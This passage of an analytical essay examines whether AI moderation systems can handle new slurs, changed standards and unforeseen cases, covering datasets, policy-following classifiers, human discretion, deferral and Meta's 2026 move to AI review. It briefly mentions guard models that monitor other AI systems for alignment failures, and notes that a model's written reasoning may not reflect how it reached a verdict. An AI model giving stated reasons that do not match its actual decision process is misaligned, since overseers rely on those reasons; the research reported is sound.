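*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) tested something close to this with models that write short computer programs. Models trained on a diverse set solved about 19 per cent of problems at the first attempt, whether or not the problems resembled their training data. Models trained on a specialised set solved 30.5 per cent of problems from that set but only about 10 per cent of others. Diverse training made performance stable but reduced accuracy on familiar problems, so a platform whose posts change little might reasonably prefer the specialised model.

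This comparison changed how often various kinds of program appeared, so it bears most directly on rare combinations. Programs with structures absent from the training data are a harder test and closer to a new form. Some evidence suggests that diversity also helps with unfamiliar kinds of case. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) studied guard models, which check the behaviour of other AI systems. Training on several additional kinds of failure sometimes improved detection of a different kind by more than the similarity between individual kinds could explain. Detection of other kinds showed no such large gain.

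Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, quotes an anonymous reviewer who took the case for breadth to its limit, arguing that modern training sets are so large that they are "not a sample at all, they are the entire data universe". Rogers replied that they are still samples, because people have unequal access to technology and much of what they write is on closed platforms such as Facebook. A new slur may spread for weeks in private groups before it appears on a public page. Even a complete record of everything written so far would omit what people write later.

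Simply adding more data can also be an inefficient way to teach a model rare patterns. Rogers cites a study in which the language model RoBERTa learned English irregular verbs from fewer than 10 million tokens of text but still struggled with island effects after 30 billion. Island effects are the grammatical restrictions that rule out questions such as "What did you meet the man who wrote?" RoBERTa is an old model, and later ones may learn such patterns more easily, but the comparison shows how unevenly a large collection of text covers what a model has to learn.

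### Unfamiliar games

Rogers also warned against drawing conclusions from software's success at chess and Go, which have known and fixed rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a newer test made up of abstract, turn-based games, does not tell players the rules. They have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. Human testers could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent when the foundation released the test in March 2026.

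By September the situation had changed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent for the same model, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. At the maximum reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

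The harness had already mattered for the previous model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of similar features on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Many reports later compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that these figures came from different harnesses. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7 per cent with 7.8 per cent, still a very large improvement in a short time.

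With the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Its notes recorded objects and rules in a compact notation that it made up for each game. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that software can apply its training only to cases that look similar. They are weaker evidence that larger datasets help, because the roughly 36-point difference between harnesses involved no additional training data, and the scores do not show how much of Astra's lead over Sol came from data rather than from other changes in training.

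The *ARC-AGI-3* games also provide little evidence about changing social standards. A player who misunderstands a game can make a move, see what happens and revise the theory, but a classifier usually has to decide about a post once, and nothing in the post shows afterwards whether the decision was right. The games have the same fixed goals for every player, whereas people disagree about what is offensive and change their minds. *ARC-AGI-3* is also designed to exclude language and knowledge of the outside world, both of which a moderator needs to understand a slur. ARC Prize itself notes that the games have closed-ended mechanics and goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

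### Collecting the missing examples: Christchurch

A platform can look for the cases it needs, pay people to produce them or generate them with software, rather than wait for a large general collection to include them. The argument for broader data is most practical when it relies on such targeted and synthetic data, because a few thousand relevant examples may be more useful than millions of ordinary ones. Facebook tried this after a terrorist attack in 2019.

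On 15 March of that year, a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast one of the attacks on Facebook Live. Facebook's software did not detect the video. In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, company executive Guy Rosen wrote that a system needs "many thousands of examples" to detect a type of content, and that such events are "thankfully rare". Another Facebook executive, Neil Potts, told British lawmakers that first-person terror footage "was a type of video we had not seen before", as Fortune (2019) reported.

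Fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast live, and nobody reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. But some users saved the video, and Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours. Finding copies is different from detecting the original broadcast, since software can compare each upload with a known video. People had cut, filmed and re-recorded this one into more than 800 visually distinct versions, which made the comparison harder. Early detection would have been valuable mainly because it might have prevented the copying.

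Facebook had very little footage of livestreamed shootings, so it collected substitutes. According to an internal document from June 2019, described in Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever*, the company assembled police and military videos, recordings of recreational shooting and simulations. Its systems had previously needed five minutes of a broadcast to detect a violation. With the new data and improvements to another tool, they could flag footage of a livestreamed shooting in about 12 seconds.

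Facebook then looked for more footage. CBS News' *Facebook to train AI systems using police firearms training videos* reported in September that American and British agencies would provide body-camera footage of firearms training. London's Metropolitan Police began filming its officers. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Firearms Officers Film Training For Counter Terrorism Initiative* says the cameras would show a shooter's perspective in a wide range of situations. The 12-second figure predates the London footage, so it cannot show what that footage added.

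The drop from five minutes to 12 seconds is a large improvement and probably the best example of new data solving a problem of this kind. It is still hard to know how well the system worked in practice, because Gizmodo does not report how many real shootings it missed or how often it flagged harmless videos. Rosen had warned that false alarms on thousands of video-game streams could cause reviewers to miss a real attack. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, based on internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reviewed in 2021, said that Facebook's AI could not consistently identify first-person shooting videos. Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021) reported that software had labelled some attackers' broadcasts as paintball games or a trip through a carwash. Neither report makes clear whether those mistakes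 came before or after the new training.

Later failures show how narrow such a collection can be. Gizmodo reported that Facebook's systems missed a man who broadcast the shooting of his girlfriend in 2020, and that a bomb threat stayed live for hours in 2021. A classifier trained on footage of people firing guns would not have learned to recognise a bomb threat.

### What someone has to think of first

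Targeted data suited the Christchurch problem because the case was a rare combination of familiar elements. Facebook already prohibited such violence, and gunfire and first-person video were both familiar from games and films. After the attack, people also knew what the missing footage would look like, so police officers could stage something similar. The same engineers could have commissioned the footage in 2018, but apparently nobody thought of it.

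Synthetic data can extend this approach to some cases that nobody can describe exactly. For example, engineers could invent 10,000 meaningless nouns, insert them into hostile and friendly sentences, and train a classifier to recognise hostility towards a group whose name it doesn't know. They would have to anticipate that new slurs will appear, but not which ones. The classifier might then catch a new slur on the first day it is used, which Alkhatib and Bernstein would not expect additional data to achieve.

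Most new words are harmless, so a classifier that catches new slurs can also flag many harmless posts. Suppose 10,000 posts a day contain a word that is absent from the training data, and 100 of those posts use the word as a slur. If the classifier catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900 posts, it produces 495 false alarms, and only about 15 per cent of the flagged posts contain a slur. That error rate may be acceptable if a person reviews the flagged posts, but not if the software removes them automatically.

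A changed standard is even harder to address with more data, because people have to choose the labels. If Facebook's engineers had collected thousands more breastfeeding photographs before the policy changed, the old labels would only have made a classifier more reliable at removing such photographs. Even if engineers generate pictures and sentences in advance, they cannot label them according to a judgment that people have not yet made.

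## The view that written rules can stand in for new examples

Once people have made such a judgment, someone can usually state it in a sentence. Supporters of the third position think that this sentence can replace a new dataset. A platform gives a general language model its current policy along with each post, and the model applies the policy to that post. When the policy handles a case badly, staff edit the policy.

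This approach still needs a lot of data, because a model has to learn ordinary language from a large collection of text before it can follow a written rule. The claim is only that a new rule or a new kind of post does not require new labelled examples.

### From policy to verdict

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model built for this purpose, in October 2025. It comes in two sizes, 120b and 20b, which anyone can download. Each request contains a policy and a text to classify. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy with four parts: instructions on how to answer, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violations from permitted content, and four to six short borderline examples.

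Suppose a platform's policy bans words that demean an ethnic group, whether or not the policy lists them. The software sends this policy to the model with the post "so nice that the ___ are moving in next door". The model first writes out its reasoning, which might be that the unknown word refers to a group of people, that "so nice" is probably sarcastic, and that the ban includes unlisted words. It then returns a verdict and, if the policy requires them, the rule number and a short reason. In OpenAI's sample output, the reason for removing a different post is that it "compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing."

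The model may also get the post wrong. If a moderator notices, finds out what the word means and adds it to the definitions, the model will apply the amended policy to similar posts that same afternoon. Nobody has to collect examples or retrain the model, although a careful team would first test the new wording on a sample of posts to see which verdicts change.

The main drawback is that writing out the reasoning takes time and computing power. OpenAI reported that safety reasoning had taken up to 16 per cent of total computing in some of its recent launches. The company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its internal version of the model, called Safety Reasoner, will examine. This can bring the original problem back, because if the small classifier doesn't flag the sarcastic post, the post never reaches the model that might have understood it. OpenAI sets these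 classifiers to select too much, which should make such misses rarer. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a different compromise, a model that accepts a custom policy and can skip the written reasoning when speed matters.

### OpenAI's own measurements

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results on two public collections: a moderation dataset that the company released in 2022, and ToxicChat, which contains users' messages to a chatbot. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged items that really are violations) with recall (the share of violations that the model flags):

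F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A third test gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right about every policy.

| Model | 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat | Several policies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 82.9% | 79.3% | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82.9% | 79.9% | 43.6% |
| Safety Reasoner | 82.8% | 81.3% | 52.2% |
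| gpt-5-thinking | 79.8% | 81.0% | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.4% | 76.7% | 32.5% |

The last row shows the general model that OpenAI trained further to make the larger safeguard model. That training added less than 3 points on the public collections and about 14 points on the third test. The third test is very strict. With ten policies, for example, a model that judged each one correctly 93 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right only 48 per cent of the time.

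None of these tests measures how the models handle anything new. The 2022 posts were three years old when OpenAI released the model, and ToxicChat covers familiar kinds of abuse. For the 2022 set, OpenAI used its own internal policies and adapted one to account for later changes. The results show that a model can apply a written policy to familiar harms about as well as other strong models can. This is useful, but it provides little evidence of how the model would handle a newly coined slur.

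OpenAI found an advantage for classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples. That is a good reason to train one for spam, which a platform receives every day. Those examples don't exist for a week-old slur, so the platform has to choose between a written rule and a classifier that wasn't trained on the word.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared written rules with past decisions more directly. They took 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged about 27 to be harmful. The best model, working from the written policy, caught about 18 of these and wrongly flagged about 15 other posts, for an F1 score of 0.60. With typical examples of past decisions in place of the detailed policy, it scored 0.59. Bluesky's own system, which combines software and human moderators, caught about three and scored 0.22.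 With so few harmful posts, the difference between 0.60 and 0.59 is too small to be meaningful, but the written policy needed much less processing. One model took more than six times as long with the examples because it had to process them again for every post.

The policy needed to be detailed. The models flagged far too much when they received only the names and short descriptions of the forbidden categories. Adding specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags.

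### Unfamiliar rules

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can apply rules they could not have learned in training. It paired each of 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots with three policies. The first contained about 16 separate rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, so that one rule could cancel or tighten another. The third had a similar structure but used invented concepts, which the policy itself defined. The models had to list every rule the chatbot had broken, and an answer counted only if the list was exactly right.

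| Model and method | Separate rules | Interacting rules | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These figures make GPT-5.5 look worse than it is, because the longer policies offered more chances for a mistake. If its errors were independent, it would have judged about 96 per cent of individual rules correctly under each of the first two policies and 94 per cent under the third. The interactions alone would then have had almost no effect on its error rate per rule, while the invented concepts would have raised it by more than half. A moderator may also not need the full list of broken rules, since a post that breaks six comes down even if the model finds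 only five.

The results for gpt-oss-safeguard are more worrying. It almost never produced a correct list once rules could modify each other, but it did far better when it judged one rule at a time and the researchers had already organised the relevant parts of the policy. A platform that uses it may therefore have to do some of the interpretation in advance. Other AI models wrote the conversations and policies and decided the correct answers by majority vote. Human experts agreed with more than 90 per cent of the labels they checked, though not all, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may be labelling errors.

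Models also have trouble with a familiar idea when the rule about it is unusual. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, gave more than 20 models different rules for the same kinds of comment. The rules for a live esports chat permitted most insults, while those for shopping reviews banned them. GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues suspect that models react to offensive words even when the rules permit them. That is plausible, but precision also tends to fall when violations are rarer, and general insults were the most common violation in the data, so part of the drop would probably have occurred even if the model had followed both sets of rules equally well.

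Both studies predate GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may do better.

### Looking up a new word

A ban on slurs does not define slurs coined after staff wrote it. If a new slur appeared after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, the model may not be able to interpret it either. Sometimes the rest of the post makes the meaning clear, but in "lots of ___ at the station today" the word could refer to commuters, football fans or an ethnic group.

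Retrieval can supply the missing fact. Before the model makes a decision, software searches the web or a glossary for the unfamiliar word and adds what it finds to the model's input. If the results show that the word is an insult for a particular ethnic group, the model can apply the existing rule, and nobody needs to amend it.

There is little direct evidence on how well this works for new words. When Dong and colleagues let one model search the web, its F1 score rose by only 0.03, and they concluded that missing facts were not the main difficulty. But they built their test from existing public datasets, which presumably contain few words that a recent model would need to look up. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) used web research earlier, to write the policy itself. This raised the average F1 score from 0.752 to 0.792 for one small model and from 0.810 to 0.831 for another.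 Both gains were measured on OpenAI's 2022 dataset, so they also concern familiar harms.

Retrieving the wrong material can make models perform worse. When Majumdar, Paul and colleagues gave the models the past violations most similar to each new post, the models did much worse than with typical examples because they flagged too many posts, often as rude. For instance, a harmless post about immigration might be presented alongside hateful ones on the same subject.

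Search also works only if someone has already explained the word. On the day a slur appears in a private group, there may be nothing to find, and the first page to define it may be wrong or written by the people who use it. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that AI "can only look backward". Search shortens the delay in recognizing a new word from years or months to perhaps days, but doesn't remove it.

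### Does the model refine its criterion before deciding?

Alkhatib and Bernstein's loop-and-a-half argument was that an official can refine a criterion before deciding a new case, while an algorithm can do so only afterwards. They applied this to policies written into a program as well as to boundaries learned from data, since both are fixed before the case arrives.

A model that reasons about a policy seems to break this pattern. Suppose Facebook's policy had said it allows breastfeeding photographs because feeding a child is not sexual and mothers should be free to share it. From those reasons, a model could work out that the exception should cover a photograph of a baby asleep at the breast, even though the baby isn't eating, but not one of an adult at the breast. It would reach both conclusions before giving a verdict and without feedback on earlier photographs, an order of events that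 Alkhatib and Bernstein attributed only to officials.

Some measurements suggest that this reasoning matters. Zhang, He and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with low and very high reasoning effort and scored it on a scale that gave credit for near matches. The extra effort made little difference for separate rules but added 5.5 points for interacting rules and 14.5 for invented concepts, where the model had to work out something unfamiliar. Dong and colleagues had mixed results. Under changing rules, reasoning raised the F1 score of DeepSeek-v3.1 from 0.60 to 0.65 and lowered that of GLM-4.5 from 0.57 to 0.55.

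The model's weights and the policy are both fixed, so apart from some randomness they already determine the verdict on every possible post. A sceptic could conclude that nothing has really been refined. But an official's character and training might also determine how they would decide every possible case, and this would not make their thinking pointless. The practical question is whether the rule's purpose affects the outcome.

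One of the better objections is that the model doesn't remember its decisions. An official can use one hard case to decide the next, but the model works out the sleeping-baby question afresh each time and could answer it differently. Staff can add each ruling to the policy, but there is a limit to how long the policy can get. According to OpenAI's guide, early testing favours policies of 400 to 600 tokens, though the model can still give reasonable results at about 10,000. At 30 tokens each, twenty rulings would fill a 600-token policy. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues count more than 26,000 words in Meta's full moderation policy.

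The verdict also depends on which model applies the policy. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues gave two models the same Bluesky policy and asked them to cite the parts they relied on. The models usually agreed, but one often labelled a post "rude" where the other cited an exception and called it safe. Two of the researchers then judged which decision was better in these cases, and agreed with each other only somewhat more often than they would have by chance. So some of this disagreement comes from the policy and the posts, and human moderators would face it too.

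It is also hard to know whether the stated reasons produced the verdict. OpenAI warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy it received. Chance and Chang (2026) found in *Policy Over Purpose* that adding explicit definitions to the instructions changed how models justified their decisions more than it changed the decisions. Officials can rationalise snap judgments too, so reasoning that looks careful is weak evidence of how either a model or an official reached a decision.

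OpenAI's guide recommends avoiding words such as "generally" and "usually" and sending ambiguous cases to people. This is sensible engineering, but those words are what give an official discretion, so leaving them out of the policy amounts to conceding that the model should not have much.

Finally, somebody has to notice the new case. In the earlier example, 20 new slurs a year caused 96,000 errors because each went largely undetected for 60 days. Suppose it took 20 days to notice the slur, 5 to agree on a response and 35 to collect labels and retrain the classifier. A written policy eliminates only the last 35 days, which reduces the total to 40,000 errors. If the model also recognised half of the missed posts from context, the total would fall to 20,000. Neumann and colleagues similarly note that editing a sentence is quick, but that people from several disciplines have to write and test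 it first.

The reply to Alkhatib and Bernstein is therefore right about timing. Software can now work out how a rule applies to a new case before it decides, so their premise no longer holds for all algorithms. Their broader claim that officials handle such cases better is still open, because none of these tests compared models with experienced officials on them.

### Which new cases a written rule can reach

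Written rules work well for rare combinations when the right answer follows from a rule. A ban on showing children cruelty covers a video of Peppa Pig being tortured at the dentist's, even if no dataset contains one. In crowd work, a requester could describe a good answer on the first day of a task, before there are any answers to compare. But written rules do little for bail decisions, because whether a defendant with an unusual mix of traits will return to court is a future event that can't be worked out from a policy.

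A new form is within reach of the existing rule if the post, a glossary or a search result reveals what the word means.

Words that have changed meaning are harder because the model has already learned another meaning. The policy can explain that "gammon" is sometimes an insult, but the model still has to work out which sense a post uses. The surrounding thread would help, but Majumdar, Paul and colleagues tested the models without it.

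Reclaimed slurs are an especially difficult example. Chance and Chang tested eight AI systems and an older classifier on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the community concerned. No system reliably matched the community's labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Only the systems that took their policy as text could be steered. The general models in the study, such as GPT-4o, are old by now. But the annotators were asked to assume that the author belonged to the group, and a platform often cannot know this, even with a better model.

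Written rules help most directly when the standard itself has changed. Facebook could have added its breastfeeding exception in one sentence, without changing millions of old labels. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image models on this situation, with pairs of cases in which the image stays the same but a different policy reverses the correct decision. A model may still fail to follow a rule that permits content it was trained to treat as offensive, as Dong and colleagues suspect. Someone also has to update the policy. If the public stops seeing videos about gender identity as sexual but the company's policy still classifies them that way, a model that follows the policy perfectly will keep withholding advertising from them.

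## The view that unforeseen cases need human judgment

Rewriting a policy takes minutes once somebody knows what it should say. Supporters of the fourth position point out that in some new cases nobody knows yet, because people have not decided what the standard should be. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In some new cases, no answer is right until someone decides.
2. The decision should come from a person who has the authority to make it and has to answer for it.
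3. A label in a training set records a decision of this kind.
4. The label therefore comes after the decision, and no dataset can contain it beforehand, however large the dataset is.

The right label for breastfeeding photographs on Facebook changed from "remove" to "keep" only when the company made an exception for them. The exception left further cases open, such as a photograph in which the baby had stopped eating. Until someone settled those cases, two careful moderators could label the same photograph differently without either making a mistake.

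### Whether an answer exists before the decision

Legal philosophers have long disagreed about whether hard cases have right answers. H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words leave some cases undecided, so a judge has to choose. For example, a rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers a car but may not settle whether a child can bring a toy one. Ronald Dworkin replied in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that the principles behind existing law usually determine an answer, even when lawyers disagree about what it is.

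If Dworkin is right that a correct answer already exists, a model that reasons well could in principle find it before anyone rules on the case. The photograph of the sleeping baby may be such a case, since the reasons for the exception seem to cover it. The argument for human judgment then has to rest on authority, because people still disagree about the answer and somebody has to settle the matter in a way that others can challenge.

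Software could also try to predict the ruling. Suppose a model trained on a company's past rulings correctly predicts nine out of ten of its policy team's decisions. The team could use these predictions to sort its queue. But if the company acts on a prediction without the team meeting, the prediction becomes the rule, and nobody has considered whether the rule is good or is responsible for defending it.

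Many new cases are not open in this way. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that campaigns against online antisemitism, described an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The caption read "- 6 million", followed by a juice-box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A platform that bans hate speech can remove this video without a new ruling, as long as its reviewer, human or not, knows the code. The same is true of most new slurs, so the argument applies mainly to changed standards and cases where a rule's purposes conflict.

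### Disagreement among annotators

Researchers often ask several annotators about each comment in a dataset, take the majority answer as correct and count how often a classifier matches it, which hides disagreement among the annotators. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon, Zhou and colleagues instead compared classifiers with the opinions of individual annotators. People sometimes contradict themselves when they judge the same comment twice, so they first estimated how often this happened and removed it as noise, leaving the annotators' stable opinions.

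A classifier for toxic comments had scored 0.95 on the usual measure, ROC AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it scored 0.73 when measured against annotators' stable opinions. Much of the disagreement therefore didn't come from carelessness, and a larger dataset with majority labels would still have hidden it. This supports the claim that some cases have no agreed answer, though they may still have a right one, since some of the annotators may be mistaken. The comments were also ordinary, so this kind of disagreement is not limited to new cases.

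The same disagreement is a problem for anyone who wants to send hard cases to people. If 70 per cent of moderators would remove a post and 30 per cent would keep it, two moderators picked at random agree only 58 per cent of the time. Whether the post stays up then depends on who is on shift. To avoid this, the platform needs someone whose ruling applies to every similar post, and a contractor who has to follow a rulebook cannot make that kind of ruling.

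The standard can also change without any announcement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) recorded more nudity and violent content on Facebook and Instagram than in the previous quarter. The company attributed the increase largely to changes in reviewers' training and working methods, which affected how they labelled the samples, so what users posted may not have changed.

### How well people use discretion

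Some of the best evidence for human discretion comes from services for homeless people. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2024) studied a period when caseworkers chose each household's help without a formula. It fitted simple rules to these choices and treated departures from the rules as discretion. Caseworkers mostly made exceptions for households that looked less vulnerable. When an exception gave a household more intensive help, the estimated benefit was significantly larger than if the caseworkers had picked households at random. Exceptions that gave a household less help did not cause a comparable loss. These estimates come from past records rather than an experiment, but they suggest that the caseworkers knew something the rules left out.

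People can also sometimes spot errors that software doesn't mark as doubtful. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child abuse hotline where software showed staff a risk score for each report. A technical fault made some scores wrong for a time. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The software had not marked these scores as doubtful, so the staff must have relied on other information about the family.

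The strongest evidence against this view comes from bail decisions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared New York City judges with an algorithm. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the study started with defendants whom lenient judges had released. The algorithm chose which of them to jail, until it had jailed as many people as a stricter judge. In simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime.

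The researchers also built a model that imitated the judges, and it did better than they did. Departures from the judges' usual pattern were apparently more often noise than insight. The opposite happened with the homelessness caseworkers. A plausible reason is that caseworkers can talk with a family about its situation, whereas a bail hearing often lasts a few minutes and a judge may react to a defendant's manner.

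These studies all concern outcomes that people can observe or estimate, such as whether a defendant came back to court, so they test how well people predict. A judge who predicts badly might still be the right person to decide how much risk a city should accept. The bail figures also average over all defendants, most of whom resemble earlier ones, so they don't show whether judges or algorithms do better with a defendant unlike any before. The homelessness study comes closer to showing this because it examines the exceptions separately.

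### The right to be an exception

If people are better than software at only some unusual cases, it matters when they step in. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) proposed a legal principle for this. Under this principle, a lender or a court should not presume that an accurate rule suits the person it is judging. It has to take reasonable care to rule out that the person is an exception, and it should take more care when a wrong decision could do more harm.

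In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider each offender's character and record. When much less is at stake, the law allows blanket rules. For example, a landlord can refuse all tenants with pets, although many pets do no damage.

A simple calculation shows how the required care can depend on harm. Let p be the probability that a harsh decision is right for this person, H the harm if it is wrong, and L the loss from failing to make it when it would have been right. The harsh decision is justified on balance only if

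p > H / (H + L).

p has to exceed 50 per cent if the harm equals the loss, and 90 per cent if the harm is nine times the loss. Cen and Raghavan's framework includes individualization and uncertainty as well as harm, because a probability that is right for a large group may be wrong for one member of it.

People who invoke the right don't have to prove that the software made a mistake about them, which matters because they usually couldn't. Cen and Raghavan point out that a decision-maker who could identify the exceptions in advance would correct the rule.

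More training data would remove only some of the exceptions. Cen and Raghavan describe four causes, each with a different remedy. If a medical condition appears only once in a dataset, more examples of it will help. If the model is too simple to represent the real pattern, the engineers need a different model. If a British court uses a model trained on American criminal cases, the model needs training on British cases. If a university's software uses only applicants' grades and main subject, training it on more past applicants won't help it identify a good candidate whose relevant experience came from a job.

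Human officials also overlook people, but they don't all make the same mistakes. If ten employers judge independently, and each has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant, the chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million. If all ten use the same software with the same error rate, the chance is 30 per cent. This is a good reason to protect exceptions even where the software is more accurate than the average recruiter.

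### Deferral and the errors it misses

With deferral, the software passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. A review threshold does this for low-confidence cases, but it ignores how reliable the moderator is. Systems that learn to defer take this into account. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the ideal rule. If y is the right label for a case x and m is the person's answer, the system should defer when

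P(m = y | x) ≥ the highest P(y | x) of any label.

The person decides whenever they are at least as likely to be right as the software. For example, if a moderator is right 90 per cent of the time and the classifier assigns its top label a probability of 70 per cent, the post goes to the moderator.

A real system, however, has only estimates of these probabilities, which it learned from old posts. The classifier gave "keep" a probability of 98 per cent for the sarcastic post about new neighbours because the slur was not in its training data. That is above the 90 per cent threshold, so nobody reviews the post. The usual method of training a system to defer does not correct this. It adds a "defer" score alongside the scores for "keep" and "remove", and raises it on examples that the person judged correctly, none of which contains the new slur. Deferral therefore helps with cases where the classifier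 has low confidence, but the classifier has high confidence in many unforeseen cases.

The person's reliability may change as well. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared, fell from about 83 per cent in the early morning to 72 per cent in the late morning. An ordinary deferral system is built as if an expert were equally good all day. Mou and colleagues built one that uses the time and the expert's recent record to decide more cases itself when the expert tires and pass more to the expert when they recover.

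They tested it on simple photographs, chest X-rays and tweets. When they replayed real annotators' answers about the photographs, accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points for three people, although the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. For hate speech, they used 24,783 tweets and simulated moderators who grew tired, warmed up and then tired, or improved with practice. The gains were 0.9 to 1.35 points.

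These improvements are useful, but they concern a different kind of drift. Mou and colleagues assume that the expert changes over time but the correct labels do not. Their simulated moderator is also equally likely to judge any tweet correctly, so a tweet containing a new word would be no harder to judge than one containing a familiar insult. The system learns about a moderator only from the cases it passes to them. If it rarely defers, it cannot detect that the moderator has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check.

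Human review can also catch errors that the software makes with high confidence. Suppose a new slur appears in 100 posts a day and the software passes 80 of them with high confidence. If the platform sends a random 1 per cent of such posts to people, there is a 55 per cent chance that a reviewer sees at least one of the 80 on the first day, and a 91 per cent chance within three days. The reviewer still has to recognise the slur. On a platform with ten million posts a day, this would require about 100,000 extra reviews daily. Checking only posts with unfamiliar words would require far fewer, but it would miss familiar words used as slurs, such as "gammon".

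### Appeals that show the similar cases

An appeal can also catch an error the software made with high confidence, because the person affected notices it without help from the software. The main weakness is that the reviewer may see only the post and the verdict. A better design would also show the reviewer, and perhaps the user, the old cases that the software treats as most similar. The network turns each item into a list of numbers, so engineers can find these cases by selecting the ones with the closest lists.

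If a video about recovering from surgery lost its advertising, its creator might be shown the closest matches, a row of pornographic videos. She could explain why the comparison is wrong without understanding the classifier, and the engineers could learn from her explanation which examples they lack. However, the closest matches are only a rough guide to what caused the decision, since the network may have relied on something the videos do not visibly share.

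When the standard has changed, the similar cases would reveal something else. A mother who appealed in 2008 would have seen other breastfeeding photographs, all correctly removed under the rule. The reviewer would have learned that the software was working as intended and that the complaint was about the rule. Such an appeal is useful only if it can reach somebody with the power to change the policy.

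### Meta's change in 2026

The argument about human judgment became a practical dispute when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began to move more of its moderation to language models. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. People would still make the most critical decisions, such as those on appeals against the loss of an account.

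Meta reported that in early tests the systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes, and user reports about impersonation of the most targeted celebrities fell by more than 80 per cent. Meta also said that the systems can adapt to "rapidly changing and regionally specific code words, emoji meanings, and slang", but it gave no figure for this claim, the one most relevant to new cases. Scams and impersonation constantly change form, but there is little doubt that platforms should prohibit them.

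Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) promises that AI will take the lead only where it consistently beats the existing systems in all tests. The company compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This is a sensible test for most posts, but where no answer is settled, it measures only whether the AI agrees with those reviewers, and the AI cannot score better than they do.

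The models also depend on earlier human judgments. Their training data included reviewers' decisions on appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which summarised Financial Times reporting. Language models had already taken over about half of human review requests, and Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. If fewer people review posts, Meta will have fewer new decisions to train the next model on.

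The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, cautiously welcomed the plan in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues wrote that it could reduce wrongful removals and improve both explanations and coverage of neglected languages. They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urged Meta to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

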